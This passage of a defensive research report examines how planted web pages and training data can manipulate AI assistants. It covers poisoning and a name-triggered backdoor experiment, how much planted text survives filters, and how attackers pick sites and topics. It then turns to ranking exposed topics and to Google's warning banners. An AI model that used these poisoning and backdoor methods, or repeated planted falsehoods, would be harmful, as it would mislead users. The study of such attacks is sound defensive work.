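| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports the figure of over 55% for false shares of 50% and above, but the detailed results show it only at 90% and 100%. The models had probably learned the right answers in their original training, which may be why most held up when half the new statements were false. The total amount of new text stayed the same, so a higher false share also meant more false statements, and the results therefore fit both hypotheses.

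*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also supports the share hypothesis. Four models that had learned two conflicting versions of a fact assigned the two nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41. This is roughly what we would expect if a model's answers reflect how often each version appeared in its training data.

If models reproduce the frequencies in their training text, they are more likely to repeat a coordinated lie than any one of several honest mistakes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a model that does this exactly. If half the documents are correct and the rest are split evenly among N different errors, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. Five errors would get 0.1 each, but a single falsehood repeated in all the incorrect documents would get 0.5. Counting a topic's false pages without checking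 whether they agree would therefore be misleading.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that training on more documents per false fact increased belief, with diminishing returns. Qwen3-8B, trained on 40 false facts, believed them at a rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The rate rose gradually, with no sign of a sudden change at around 250 documents.

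The best evidence that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training text comes from an experiment on brands. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training text, the preference for the favoured company rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, so it was also trained on about 20 times as much planted text (roughly 520,000 tokens against 26,000). But larger models also learn more from each example, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole difference. And praise for Boeing doesn't contradict most of what people write about Airbus, so existing coverage may protect less against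 a change in preference than against a false claim.

Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing an assistant. In the largest model, the effect fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. This suggests that tests on models without this training overstate what users would see, though the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to commercial assistants.

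#### Rare subjects and plausible claims

Studies comparing rare subjects with common ones have had conflicting results. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that altered facts caused 54.6% more inaccuracy on long-tail knowledge than on dominant topics. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. But their specialised questions came from subjects such as chemistry, where a fact like the atomic number of gold appears in a great many documents. They may have compared well-known facts with very well-known ones. If so, their finding is weak evidence about a small company or a new drug.

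Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, grouped 24 false claims by how strongly existing knowledge contradicted them. They usually trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 artificial documents per claim. For example, it readily accepted that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf league. It also learned to use a false law of gravity in physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. For the more plausible claims, 2,000 documents repeated many times worked about as well as 40,000 different ones. For one implausible claim, switching to the repeated documents cut the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

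False claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which no training text contradicted, were planted successfully. This is weaker evidence for the importance of data voids than it seems, because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events. The false versions, in which the events never happened, were already likely given the model's training data.

The most useful predictor was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before this training. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the study's measures. A defender with access to a model's probabilities could measure this before an attack, but only for a specific falsehood. The probability reflects both how well the training data cover the topic and how plausible the falsehood is, so a high value doesn't by itself reveal a data void.

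The share of coverage probably matters for false facts, but the evidence is weaker than for retrieval. Ranking topics by how sparsely they are covered is a reasonable starting point for estimating training risk, as long as defenders don't assume that heavily covered topics are safe.

### Clean data that strengthened a backdoor

Adding clean text to the training data can make an attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. Another copy, trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never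 when it didn't.

Extra training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model, which in simplified form is:

Poisoned lists: effect of the number task + effect of "Michael" = German

Clean lists: effect of the number task = no German

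If the model is trained on only the poisoned lists, it can associate German with continuing lists of numbers, so nothing unusual happens when Michael asks for a story. Adding the clean lists rules out that association and leaves the name as the explanation for the German. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed "Michael" from the poisoned lists, and unrelated clean data did not produce it.

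The backdoor grew stronger as the poisoned share of the training data fell from 100% to less than 5%, so that share is a poor guide to how strong this kind of attack will be. A developer who tests suspicious documents without other training data could also wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

The experiment doesn't show that publishing accurate articles strengthens a lie. The clean lists did not correct anything, and the researchers gave small models extra training instead of training models from scratch. The most similar kind of data void is a strategic new term that only false documents use. Reliable articles that cover the subject but avoid the term might not weaken the model's association between the term and the falsehood. That is speculation, but it is one reason to include the manipulators' wording in a correction.

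### What keeps planted text out

Most text on the web never reaches a model, because developers filter it first. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive by replacing readers' comments in stored copies of web pages and running a public filtering process on the result. About 72% of the inserted passages survived the conversion of web pages to plain text. Of those, 5.5% got through the filters:

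0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.04

About 4% of the planted text survived the filters, which rejected whole pages for reasons such as length, repetition, poor writing or not being in English, rather than by recognising planted text. Ordinary comments did only slightly better, with 7.2% getting through. Other developers use different filters, so the 4% is only a rough guide. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from articles, treat pages where anyone can post without an account as riskier, and look for text that appears on a page between one crawl and the next.

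Deduplication, which removes repeated text, should work better against campaigns that copy the same article many times. Bergmanis and colleagues discarded a document from TildeOpen's training data if more than half of it repeated paragraphs they had already seen. That should remove most exact copies of a Pravda article, but not translations or thorough rewrites. Their English data was too large for this step, so they relied on the deduplication its compilers had done. In the test by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because the pages around the inserted passages differed.

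Small languages get less protection. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text could more easily make up much of the text available in them. Developers may also train on the same text more than once. TildeOpen's developers used their Latvian data about 2.35 times, so any planted page that survived the filters would count more than twice.

Quality filters let through much propaganda because it is well written. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models. Most of these articles come from outlets that publish openly for human readers, so they are not evidence of LLM grooming. But their presence suggests that a developer who wants to exclude a state's propaganda has to block its sites by name, as Tilde did.

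### Slower to start and harder to undo

The BBC reporter's web page about hot dogs changed assistants' answers within a day, but a document planted in training data has no effect until a new model is trained on it. Training-data poisoning is therefore almost useless in the first hours of a crisis and poorly suited to use late in an election campaign.

Manipulating an AI's answers through retrieval takes less planted text than doing so through training. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a single misleading document raised the rate of false conclusions from 0% to 54.7%, and five documents raised it only to 58.3%. One training document per fact produced a belief rate of 0.08 in Qwen3-8B. The experiments used different models and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

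Learned falsehoods last longer, because deleting a page doesn't change a model already trained on it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors they tested, at a speed that depended on how they had introduced it. An assistant can also correct a learned falsehood by retrieving a reliable page. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) confirms that models rely less on memory for obscure subjects, so retrieval should work best on those, provided a reliable page exists.

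Correcting a planted falsehood may not undo all of its effects. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained false capitals into models, then had them play a game in which a fixed rule picked a city based on their yes-or-no answers. Later training on the truth restored the correct capitals in answers to direct questions but did not fully correct the choices in the game.

They also trained a model on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed there had been more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After the model was trained on 100 such passages, 15 of its 36 answers contained claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were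 to prompts that didn't mention arson. Answers often still described the arrests even when they left out the false number, so defenders need to test summaries and briefings as well as direct questions about the figure.

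## Ranking topics before an attack

Defenders can't check every question people might ask an AI assistant, so they have to choose where to start. They need a way to compare a topic with almost no coverage that few people ask about with a better-covered one that interests millions. In 2020 First Draft, an organisation that helped journalists deal with misinformation, tried to make that comparison for COVID-19.

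### Data deficits

First Draft's *Data deficits* opens with a rumour about the disinfectant Dettol. On 25 January 2020, people began asking why old Dettol bottles had the word "coronavirus" on the back. By 30 January, the question had turned into a viral claim that Dettol kills the new virus. Africa Check published a fact check on 4 February, ten days after the questions began, and Full Fact followed on 17 February.

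First Draft uses the term "data deficit" for a topic that many people want information on but where credible information is in short supply, either because nobody has written it or because it isn't reaching them. A data void can exist without demand. The Texas community of Harrold-Oklaunion was a void but not a deficit, because hardly anyone was searching for it.

Together with researchers at the University of Sheffield, First Draft built a dashboard with a score for each country:

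data deficit score = search interest in "coronavirus" / number of fact checks

First Draft measured search interest with Google Trends and supply with 9,722 fact checks from the first half of 2020. It divided each fact check among countries according to where the website's visitors lived. If 70% of a site's traffic came from the United States, each of its fact checks added 0.7 to the American total.

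First Draft described the score as crude and meant it to prompt a closer look. Its main weakness for ranking topics is that it covers a whole subject, so it can miss gaps within that subject. For example, a country could have hundreds of fact checks on the coronavirus but none on Dettol. The score also divides by the number of fact checks, so it has no value when there are none, which is the case a defender most wants to find. Adding one to the number of fact checks would fix the division, but the score would still miss gaps within a subject.

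First Draft asked whether anyone could predict data deficits, and left the question open. Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026), in *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media*, developed a more careful measure, which compares supply and demand with their own usual levels:

gap = (supply today / average supply) − (demand today / average demand)

Suppose a vaccine normally gets 100 posts and 1,000 Wikipedia page views a day. On the day a government suspends it, there are 200 posts and 6,000 page views. Supply (posts) is 2 times its normal level and demand (page views) is 6 times, so the gap is 2 − 6 = −4. The method removes the long-term trend and the weekly pattern from the gap, then flags a void if the remainder is unusually low.

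Scalco and colleagues applied this to five COVID-19 vaccines in six European countries. The longest voids lasted 29 days. During voids, sites with NewsGuard's lowest credibility rating accounted for 27.3% of the rated posts on Twitter, compared with 22.5% at normal times. On Facebook the figures were 6.1% and 5.5%. These differences are modest, and the researchers don't claim that voids caused unreliable posts or the reverse.

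The method suits sudden events better than long-lasting gaps. Because it divides each series by its own average, a little-known company with two posts and ten searches a day looks balanced as long as those numbers hold steady. It also counts every post as supply, reliable or not, so a large amount of planted content would appear to close the void. The averages cover the whole period, including days after the one being measured, so the published version can only describe the past. A defender could fix that by averaging only earlier days.

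The method can miss even sudden gaps. When the researchers inserted artificial spikes into made-up data, almost everything it flagged was one of those spikes, but judging by their scores, it found only about half of the largest ones. They could not run a similar check on real voids because, they note, no validated list of past voids exists.

### What a defender can measure

#### Demand

Search data shows interest in a topic, but not how many people ask an assistant about it. Google Trends reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the peak for the chosen period, and a zero may only mean too few searches to report. Wikipedia publishes actual page views, but only for subjects that already have a page. Both sources therefore work worst for new and obscure topics, where data voids are most common.

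Growth in demand for information may be more useful than the level of demand. *The production of information in the attention economy* (2014) found that demand often rises before anyone supplies the information, so a jump in searches could give defenders some warning. According to the same study, page requests are a biased measure for low-traffic subjects such as small towns, because some requests don't come from people who want information.

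The companies that run AI assistants know what people ask but don't publish those records, as *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* notes. First Draft's *Why we need a Google Trends for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok* makes a similar complaint about social media and argues for public search data. Google's *COVID-19*, a blog post from early in the pandemic, says fact-checkers and health authorities need help identifying the topics people are searching for. Until AI companies share this data, defenders have to assume that questions to assistants roughly follow ordinary searches, and nobody outside those companies can check that assumption.

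#### Independent reliable sources

Counting pages overstates how much reliable material there is, because many pages may repeat one source. First Draft's *The Covid-19 and other vaccines* found that much of the reporting on vaccine trials relied entirely on drug companies' press releases. Ten such articles about one trial amount to a single source. The report also found an oversupply of news about the trials but little that explained why governments shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits.

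AI-written text makes page counts even less informative. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least connected websites and 11.6% on the most connected. An AI-edited page can be accurate, but when text takes very little effort to produce, the number of pages is weaker evidence of how many people have checked a fact. The problem is probably worst for obscure topics, which often depend on small websites.

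A better count starts from a specific question. The defender searches for it in several wordings, keeps only the pages that answer it, and traces each answer to its origin. Pages that go back to the same press release, study or blog post count as one source. By this method, all the early pages on bixonimania, the invented eye disease, would have counted as one unreliable source.

How to scale this count is harder to settle, because going from no sources to one may protect a topic far more than going from ten to eleven, and no experiment has measured that. Some evidence from another field suggests that having more sources does protect a topic. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found that AI security agents rejected false claims about well-documented software flaws but consistently adopted claims about newer flaws that they could check only by running the software.

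#### Whether assistants can already answer

Asking the assistants directly is quick, and it tests the pages they find. Prior knowledge density, the share of assistants that make a specific claim about a topic, is a crude version of this test because it counts invented answers as knowledge. When Guerra and colleagues put 23 of their claims to ChatGPT before publishing anything, three answers contained unsupported statements. A defender therefore has to repeat each question several times and mark each answer as right, wrong or "not enough information". An answer of "not enough information" is the clearest sign of a void and also the safest answer an assistant could give about one.

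#### Training data

Developers of commercial assistants rarely publish their training data, but a defender can search open collections of similar text. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of text used to train RedPajama, an open model. They counted how often phrases from a question appeared in that text and checked whether the counts predicted correct answers.

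On general knowledge questions, phrase counts predicted correct answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence in its own answer was a better predictor. Adding phrase counts to that confidence raised the best accuracy from about 78% to at most 78.1% on one set of questions, and from 64% to 73% on another.

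A phrase count is a weak signal because a phrase can appear often in text that doesn't answer the question being asked. For example, "Communist Manifesto" may appear thousands of times in passages that don't mention Marx or Engels. The study was also about predicting ordinary mistakes and did not involve planted content. At most, a defender could use these counts to pick out, with little effort, names that hardly appear anywhere, and then test those names on assistants.

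#### Attacker interest and harm

Nobody has a record of all attempts to plant content, because failed attempts leave little trace and successful ones may go unnoticed. A defender can instead look at who has targeted similar topics before, who would profit, and whether an election or a product launch is coming. A defender can also look at old falsehoods, which can be adapted to new events. First Draft found that anti-vaccine groups adapted familiar claims to the pandemic. For example, the general claim that vaccines are unsafe became a false claim that the flu vaccine made people more likely to catch COVID-19.

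Cost rules out very few attackers. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, the researchers paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research topic. The service published 13 posts, and one assistant cited one of them within an hour. One purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such services succeed, but at that price even a small expected profit could make an attempt worthwhile.

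Rating harm is a matter of judgement, but a defender can at least use the same scale for every topic, based on how much is at stake in money, health or safety and whether a user could undo the damage.

### Combining the signals

The earlier calculation of affected answers multiplied the chance of planting, the chance of use and the number of questions. To rank topics by harm, it needs two more terms:

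expected harm = questions asked × chance of planting × chance of use × chance of no warning × harm per answer

The evidence for these terms is uneven.

| Term | What a defender can use | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Searches and page views | Indirect, since AI companies keep the real figures |
| Chance of planting | Past campaigns, likely profit, upcoming events | Mostly a guess |
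| Chance of use | Experiments, prior coverage, test questions | Measured for harmless claims |
| Chance of no warning | The 56-claim experiment | Measured, but on older models |
| Harm per answer | A fixed scale | A judgement |

Defenders can use the sources and test questions to raise or lower the estimated chance of use for a particular topic, though the formula doesn't name either. They also have to guess how far to adjust the estimate, because the 56-claim experiment did not score how much coverage each claim's topic had.

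#### Two hypothetical topics

Suppose one topic is an odd detail about a trade fair and the other is a loaded question about a medicine. In the terms of the 56-claim experiment, the first is breaking news and the second is a problematic query. Suppose also that an attacker would use a new website that Google knows about, which the experiment called medium visibility. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the logarithm of the odds that an answer uses the planted page, with the assistant, tone, subject area and page style at their average:

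Trade fair: −2.52 + 1.27 + 1.23 = −0.02

Medicine: −2.52 − 1.24 + 1.23 = −2.53

We convert a value *x* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*), which gives about 50% for the trade fair and 7% for the medicine. The medicine estimate agrees with the raw results, in which the four problematic queries on medium-visibility sites succeeded in 3 of 36 answers, or 8%.

About 73% of the answers with planted content in that experiment had no warning. If everything else is equal, the trade fair comes out far ahead:

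| | Trade fair | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of planting | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of use | 50% | 7% |
| Chance of no warning | 73% | 73% |
| Harm per answer | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected harm** | **365** | **51** |

The trade fair's lead is about sevenfold, so the order reverses if the other terms favor the medicine by more than that. The medicine's expected harm rises to 511 if either people ask about it 100,000 times or a wrong answer about it does ten times as much damage. With both changes it rises to 5,110, or 14 times that of the trade fair. Real differences in demand and harm can easily be this large.

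The warning term hardly affects the ranking of topics. Guerra and colleagues' regression on warnings implies that about 68% of answers would lack a warning for breaking news, 73% for problematic queries and 92% for outdated terms. The largest of these differences changes the result by a factor of only 1.4. A defender in a hurry could therefore leave warnings out of the ranking, although they matter for estimating total harm.

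#### How precise the score can be

Multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more exact than it is. Suppose a defender's estimates are typically off by a factor of 3 for demand, 10 for planting, 3 for use and 5 for harm, and that the errors are independent. Independent errors in a product combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, on a logarithmic scale:

√(0.48² + 1² + 0.48² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.4

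Since 10 to the power 1.4 is about 25, the final score would typically be off by a factor of 25. These error sizes are made up, but with errors of roughly this size, the difference between scores of 365 and 511 means nothing. Sorting topics into a few broad bands would reflect this uncertainty better than ranking them from 1 to 200. Better information about the chance of planting would help most, because halving the uncertainty about demand would change little while that chance remains so poorly known.

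The errors may not be independent either. Attackers prefer topics that many people ask about, so a defender who underestimates demand will probably underestimate the chance of planting too. That would push the total error above 25.

### Topics that don't behave like their kind

The 50% and 7% are for a typical claim of each kind, and individual claims vary widely around them. Using the variation that Guerra and colleagues could not explain, a claim one standard deviation below or above the typical one would have these chances of use:

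| | Below | Typical | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Problematic query | 2% | 7% | 24% |

If we picked one problematic query and one breaking-news claim at random, the problematic query would therefore have the higher chance of use about one time in ten. For breaking news and strategic new terms, whose coefficients are closer, the ranking would be wrong almost three times in ten. Both figures assume the coefficients are exact, so the true error rates are probably higher.

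The variation also raises the average for problematic queries to about 12%, because a few claims do much better than the typical 7%. A defender adding up expected harm across many topics should use the 12% average.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether three AI agents would use planted datasets when they researched five topics. The attack's success also varied by topic, only partly because the agents found the data more often for some topics than for others. The study suggests that agents may have weaker expectations about subjects full of theoretical jargon, such as "AI-driven cognitive offloading", and so have less reason to doubt a false result.

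A defender can first sort topics by the kind of void, but should then test the highest-ranked ones individually. This doesn't require publishing anything. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov added text to search results before they reached an agent, and a defender could do the same with a private copy of an agent. This test shows what happens after a system retrieves a false page, but not how likely the system is to retrieve one.

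### How to test the forecast

No published study appears to have ranked topics by exposure, fixed the list in advance and then counted which ones manipulators hit. Guerra and colleagues explained their results after seeing them, and Scalco and colleagues looked for voids in old data. Either approach can produce a formula that fits past data well but predicts new attacks poorly.

A proper test would begin with a file that nobody can alter later. It would list the topics, the exact questions, the assistants, the number of repetitions, the end date, and the probability that each topic will be affected. It would also define "affected", because otherwise a defender could make a failed forecast look correct by counting any poor answer. For example, a topic might count as affected if at least two of 20 answers repeat a false claim that the defender can trace to planted content.

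#### Testing the terms separately

A defender can test how likely assistants are to use planted pages by publishing harmless ones, after predicting which of them assistants will repeat. Guerra and colleagues kept real people and medical advice out of their pages, did not promote them, and took them all down afterwards. The study cost $1,080, but inventing believable claims took so much manual work that they doubt anyone could produce many more than 56.

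The highest-ranked topics are likely to be ones where a false page could hurt somebody, so researchers can't ethically run these probes on them. They have to test a harmless substitute, such as a claim about a fictional spice in place of one about a real drug. Taking a page down doesn't end the risk immediately, because some assistants kept citing deleted articles for days.

Probes also can't measure how likely an attacker is to plant material on a topic, because the researcher does the planting. A defender has to monitor real topics over time to measure that.

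#### Scoring the whole list

Suppose a defender ranks 200 topics by risk, and manipulators affect ten of them over the next six months. If six of those ten were among the 20 ranked highest, 30% of the top 20 were affected, six times the 5% rate for all topics.

If the defender watched only the top 20 of the 200 topics, attacks on the other 180 would go unseen, and the ranking would seem to have predicted every attack. The defender therefore has to check the lower-ranked topics, or at least a random sample of them, as often as the top 20. The defender also has to record any topic on which someone publishes reliable material during the test, because a correct forecast can look wrong if it leads people to prevent the attack.

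Calibration is a separate question from ranking. If a forecaster gives 20 topics a 30% chance each, about six should be affected. A common measure that rewards both good ranking and good calibration is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for an affected topic and 0 for any other, and lower scores are better. In the example, giving all 200 topics a 5% chance would score 0.0475. Giving the top 20 a 30% chance and the rest 2.2% would score about 0.0406, which is 15% better. The improvement is small because most topics are never attacked, so giving every topic the same low chance is usually close to right.

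The most important comparison is between the full formula and a ranking of topics from the fewest independent reliable sources to the most. If the simpler ranking catches as many attacks, the formula's guesses about attackers and harm add work without improving accuracy. Comparing the formula with a ranking by search demand alone would also be useful, since the state-backed campaigns mostly targeted subjects with large audiences.

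Ten affected topics would be too few to show whether the formula or the source count works better. If the formula identified six and the source count identified four, the difference could easily be luck. Several organisations could pool their results or run the test for longer, but assistants change so quickly that results from the first year might no longer apply by the third.

The test should score expected harm separately from the number of topics affected. A list designed to prevent harm may rank a rare but dangerous bank scam above a dozen likelier hoaxes. Counting topics alone would make that list look worse, even though it ranked them as intended.

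### Attackers who adapt

Manipulators can change their targets in response to a forecast. If they learn that defenders watch certain phrases, they can switch to others, as white nationalists did after press coverage changed the search results for one of their slogans.

Attackers can also raise their chance of success on a given topic by choosing a different site. With the same coefficients as before, moving the false page from a new website to an established one would raise the chance of use from 50% to 83% for the trade fair and from 7% to 29% for the medicine. A defender who had ranked the medicine low because of the 7% would have underestimated the chance by a factor of about four. It would be safer to calculate the score for several kinds of site and look for topics that rank high in all of them.

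Random checks help against attackers who avoid the top of the list. If a defender spends a fifth of their time on topics chosen at random from the rest of the list, no topic is completely safe to attack. These checks also provide the data on low-ranked topics needed to test the ranking fairly.

### Should anyone publish the list?

A ranked list of unanswered questions would help anyone who wants to answer them, including people who want to spread false answers. First Draft took this risk in 2020, when it named the vaccine topics with the worst data deficits. These topics included whether mRNA vaccines alter DNA, why vaccines contain aluminium and what side effects the oral polio vaccine has. In the same report, First Draft warned that bad actors could exploit such gaps.

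First Draft's list of deficits probably revealed little to manipulators, because it was based on posts that already exploited them. Of 29 posts that mentioned aluminium or genetically modified organisms, only one supplied important context. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Misinformation Alerts* also cover claims already in circulation. They rank false health claims as high, medium or low risk and recommend debunking the high-risk ones directly. A forecast is more sensitive because it may point to a gap that no manipulator has noticed.

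Publishing the ranking may raise the chance of planting, but it may also lower the chance of use if reliable writers respond. Suppose that before publication a topic has a 10% chance of planting and a 50% chance of use, which multiply to 5%. If publication doubles the chance of planting to 20% but new reliable pages cut the chance of use to 15%, the product falls to 3%. If nobody writes those pages, it rises to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest naming a gap publicly only when somebody has agreed to fill it.

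Keeping the list entirely secret would defeat its purpose. Poynter (2020) reports First Draft's recommendation that news organisations and misinformation researchers work together to identify the biggest deficits, which they can't do without sharing what they find. A compromise used in software security is to warn the company that can fix a flaw before describing it in public. Guerra and colleagues, for example, found that ChatGPT's website exposed details of its internal searches, and told OpenAI before submitting their paper. A defender could likewise send specific questions to the health agency, company or newsroom that can answer them, and publish only the method and the broad categories.

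Keeping the predictions secret makes testing harder, because outsiders need to know that the forecaster didn't change them afterwards. To prove this, the forecaster can publish a hash of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents. The hash doesn't reveal the topics, but changing even one prediction would produce a different hash. Once the test is over and reliable pages exist, the forecaster can release the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

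## Monitoring gaps and warning users

Ranking topics by their exposure to manipulation protects users only if someone then notices the gaps and either fills them or warns the people asking. Good monitoring would find most data voids before many users reach them and would raise few false alarms. Google ran a system like this on its ordinary search results, using warning banners, and Robertson and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested it from outside the company.

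### Google's banners

Google used three banners. The low-relevance banner told users that few pages matched their search well, and the low-quality banner told them that the results might be unreliable. The third appeared when results were changing quickly. Slashdot's *Google Starts Warning Users If Search Results Are Likely To Be Poor* quotes Google's 2021 explanation that this banner was for "rapidly evolving" topics that only a narrow set of sources had covered so far.

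The researchers collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts that linked to search results pages. This gave them a wide range of searches that people had urged others to make, without choosing the topics themselves. They ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

About 1% of the queries produced a Google warning banner, and at least 98% of those banners were for low relevance. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries in the first round, or about one in 5,000. The banner for fast-changing results appeared for two queries in each of the first two rounds and ten in the third. Many of the queries were years old by then, so the study can't show how quickly Google warned people about breaking news.

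The low-quality banners were also inconsistent over time. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, usually about four hours apart. Forty queries always had the banner, 166 never did, and 90 sometimes did (the other five returned no results). The query "mrna prions", which refers to a debunked claim about COVID-19 vaccines, had a banner 56 times out of 73, so someone searching for it at a random time had about a one in four chance of seeing no warning.

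Google's banner warning of low-quality results never appeared on searches limited to specific websites, however unreliable the sites were. Google says it respects users' choice to look for low-quality material, but someone who clicks a ready-made search link in a post may not know that it limits the search to certain sites.

Google's banners warning of low-quality search results disappeared in August 2024. Google updated its search system that month, but better results don't explain the change. For queries that had the banner in both earlier rounds, the websites' average quality rating fell from 0.627 to 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Williams (2025), in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google’s Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, Google didn't announce the change, and the researchers don't know its reasons.

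### How many voids the banners missed

To estimate how many voids had no warning, Robertson and colleagues trained a small neural network on the links between queries and the websites they returned, using Google's banners warning of low-quality results as examples. They counted a search as a void if the network predicted with at least 90% confidence that it should have a banner. They also tried a simpler definition, an average website rating of 0.5 or less.

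| Share of searches | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google showed a low-quality banner | 0.021% | 0.015% | 0% |
| The network predicted one | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |
| Average website rating of 0.5 or less | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |

The network counted about 58 times as many voids as banners in the first round and 29 times as many in the second.

Those multiples are uncertain. The network flagged about 16,000 searches in the first round, but two people checked only its 20 most confident predictions and judged about 78% of them correct. Fifteen of the 20 came from one campaign, the "Children's Immortality Project", whose founder argues that children die only because adults teach them about death. The campaign also seemed to account for 141 of the 301 banners Google showed in the first round. The check therefore shows that the network can recognise this campaign,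 but it is much weaker evidence about whether the network would recognise a false page about a new drug.

The website ratings produce a similar total, which makes a large shortfall more believable. But the ratings would miss many voids, because new and obscure sites often have none. In the results compared for queries that once had low-quality banners, 81% to 90% of the websites had no rating.

Both methods mainly find voids that unreliable sites have already filled. Google's low-relevance banner could give an earlier signal because it appears when few pages match a search, possibly before anyone has planted content. The banner was still appearing in September 2024, but it was most strongly associated with long queries, so many banners probably reflect awkward wording rather than a real gap.

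### The cost of a false alarm

Robertson and colleagues suggest that Google preferred missing a void to showing an unnecessary banner. One reason may be that voids are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. In a test where a quarter of the searches had a banner, the researchers' network found 78% of the banners, and 92% of its alarms were correct. This implies a false alarm on about 2.3% of the searches without a banner. Suppose that 1% of all searches are voids and that Google applied the network to a million searches:

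True alarms: 10,000 × 0.78 = 7,800

False alarms: 990,000 × 0.023 ≈ 22,800

Only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Requiring 90% confidence, as the researchers did when they counted voids, would reduce the false alarms but miss more voids.

Unnecessary warnings can make people doubt reliable information. Robertson and colleagues cite research showing that warnings generally help people judge poor search results, but that a warning about a source's unknown reputation may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources. Alyukov and colleagues similarly caution in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that panic about disinformation can make people more skeptical of credible material.

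A defender can set the threshold by comparing the two kinds of error. A warning is worthwhile when:

chance of a void × harm the warning prevents > chance of no void × harm of an unnecessary warning

If a missing warning does four times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the defender should warn whenever the chance of a void is above 20%. If wrongly removing a page does four times as much harm as leaving a false one up, the defender should remove a page only when the chance that it is false is above 80%. These ratios are made up, but they show why a detector can be good enough to justify a warning but not a removal. The same reasoning suggests using a lower threshold for warnings about medicines than for warnings about song lyrics.

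### What Google does in its AI answers

Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass their data-void warnings on to the assistants that use them. The changes Google has described since then mostly concern the pages it draws on. On 15 May 2026 it clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it already enforced these rules. Sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from results, but neither penalty involves warning users that an answer depends on one unknown page.

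Google may also be changing the answers themselves. In the BBC's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), Germain, the reporter behind the hot-dog hoax, describes seeing more labels on answers from Google and other companies. Lily Ray, a consultant on AI search, suspects that Google and ChatGPT now leave out some companies that rank themselves first, even when they cite the company's page. These outside observations don't show how often either happens. The same week, another search specialist still got Google to tell people he was good at building sandcastles.

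Google can also decline to write an AI summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit from March and April 2026, found summaries on 13.7% of trending queries and less often on politically sensitive topics. A user who sees no summary doesn't learn why. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026) reports that when Google can't generate a summary, it sometimes shows a web page excerpt that looks like one. A Google executive agreed that this was unclear and asked for improvements. Users could also mistake an AI summary for a web page excerpt, since Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, found that some summaries on desktop computers lacked the AI label.

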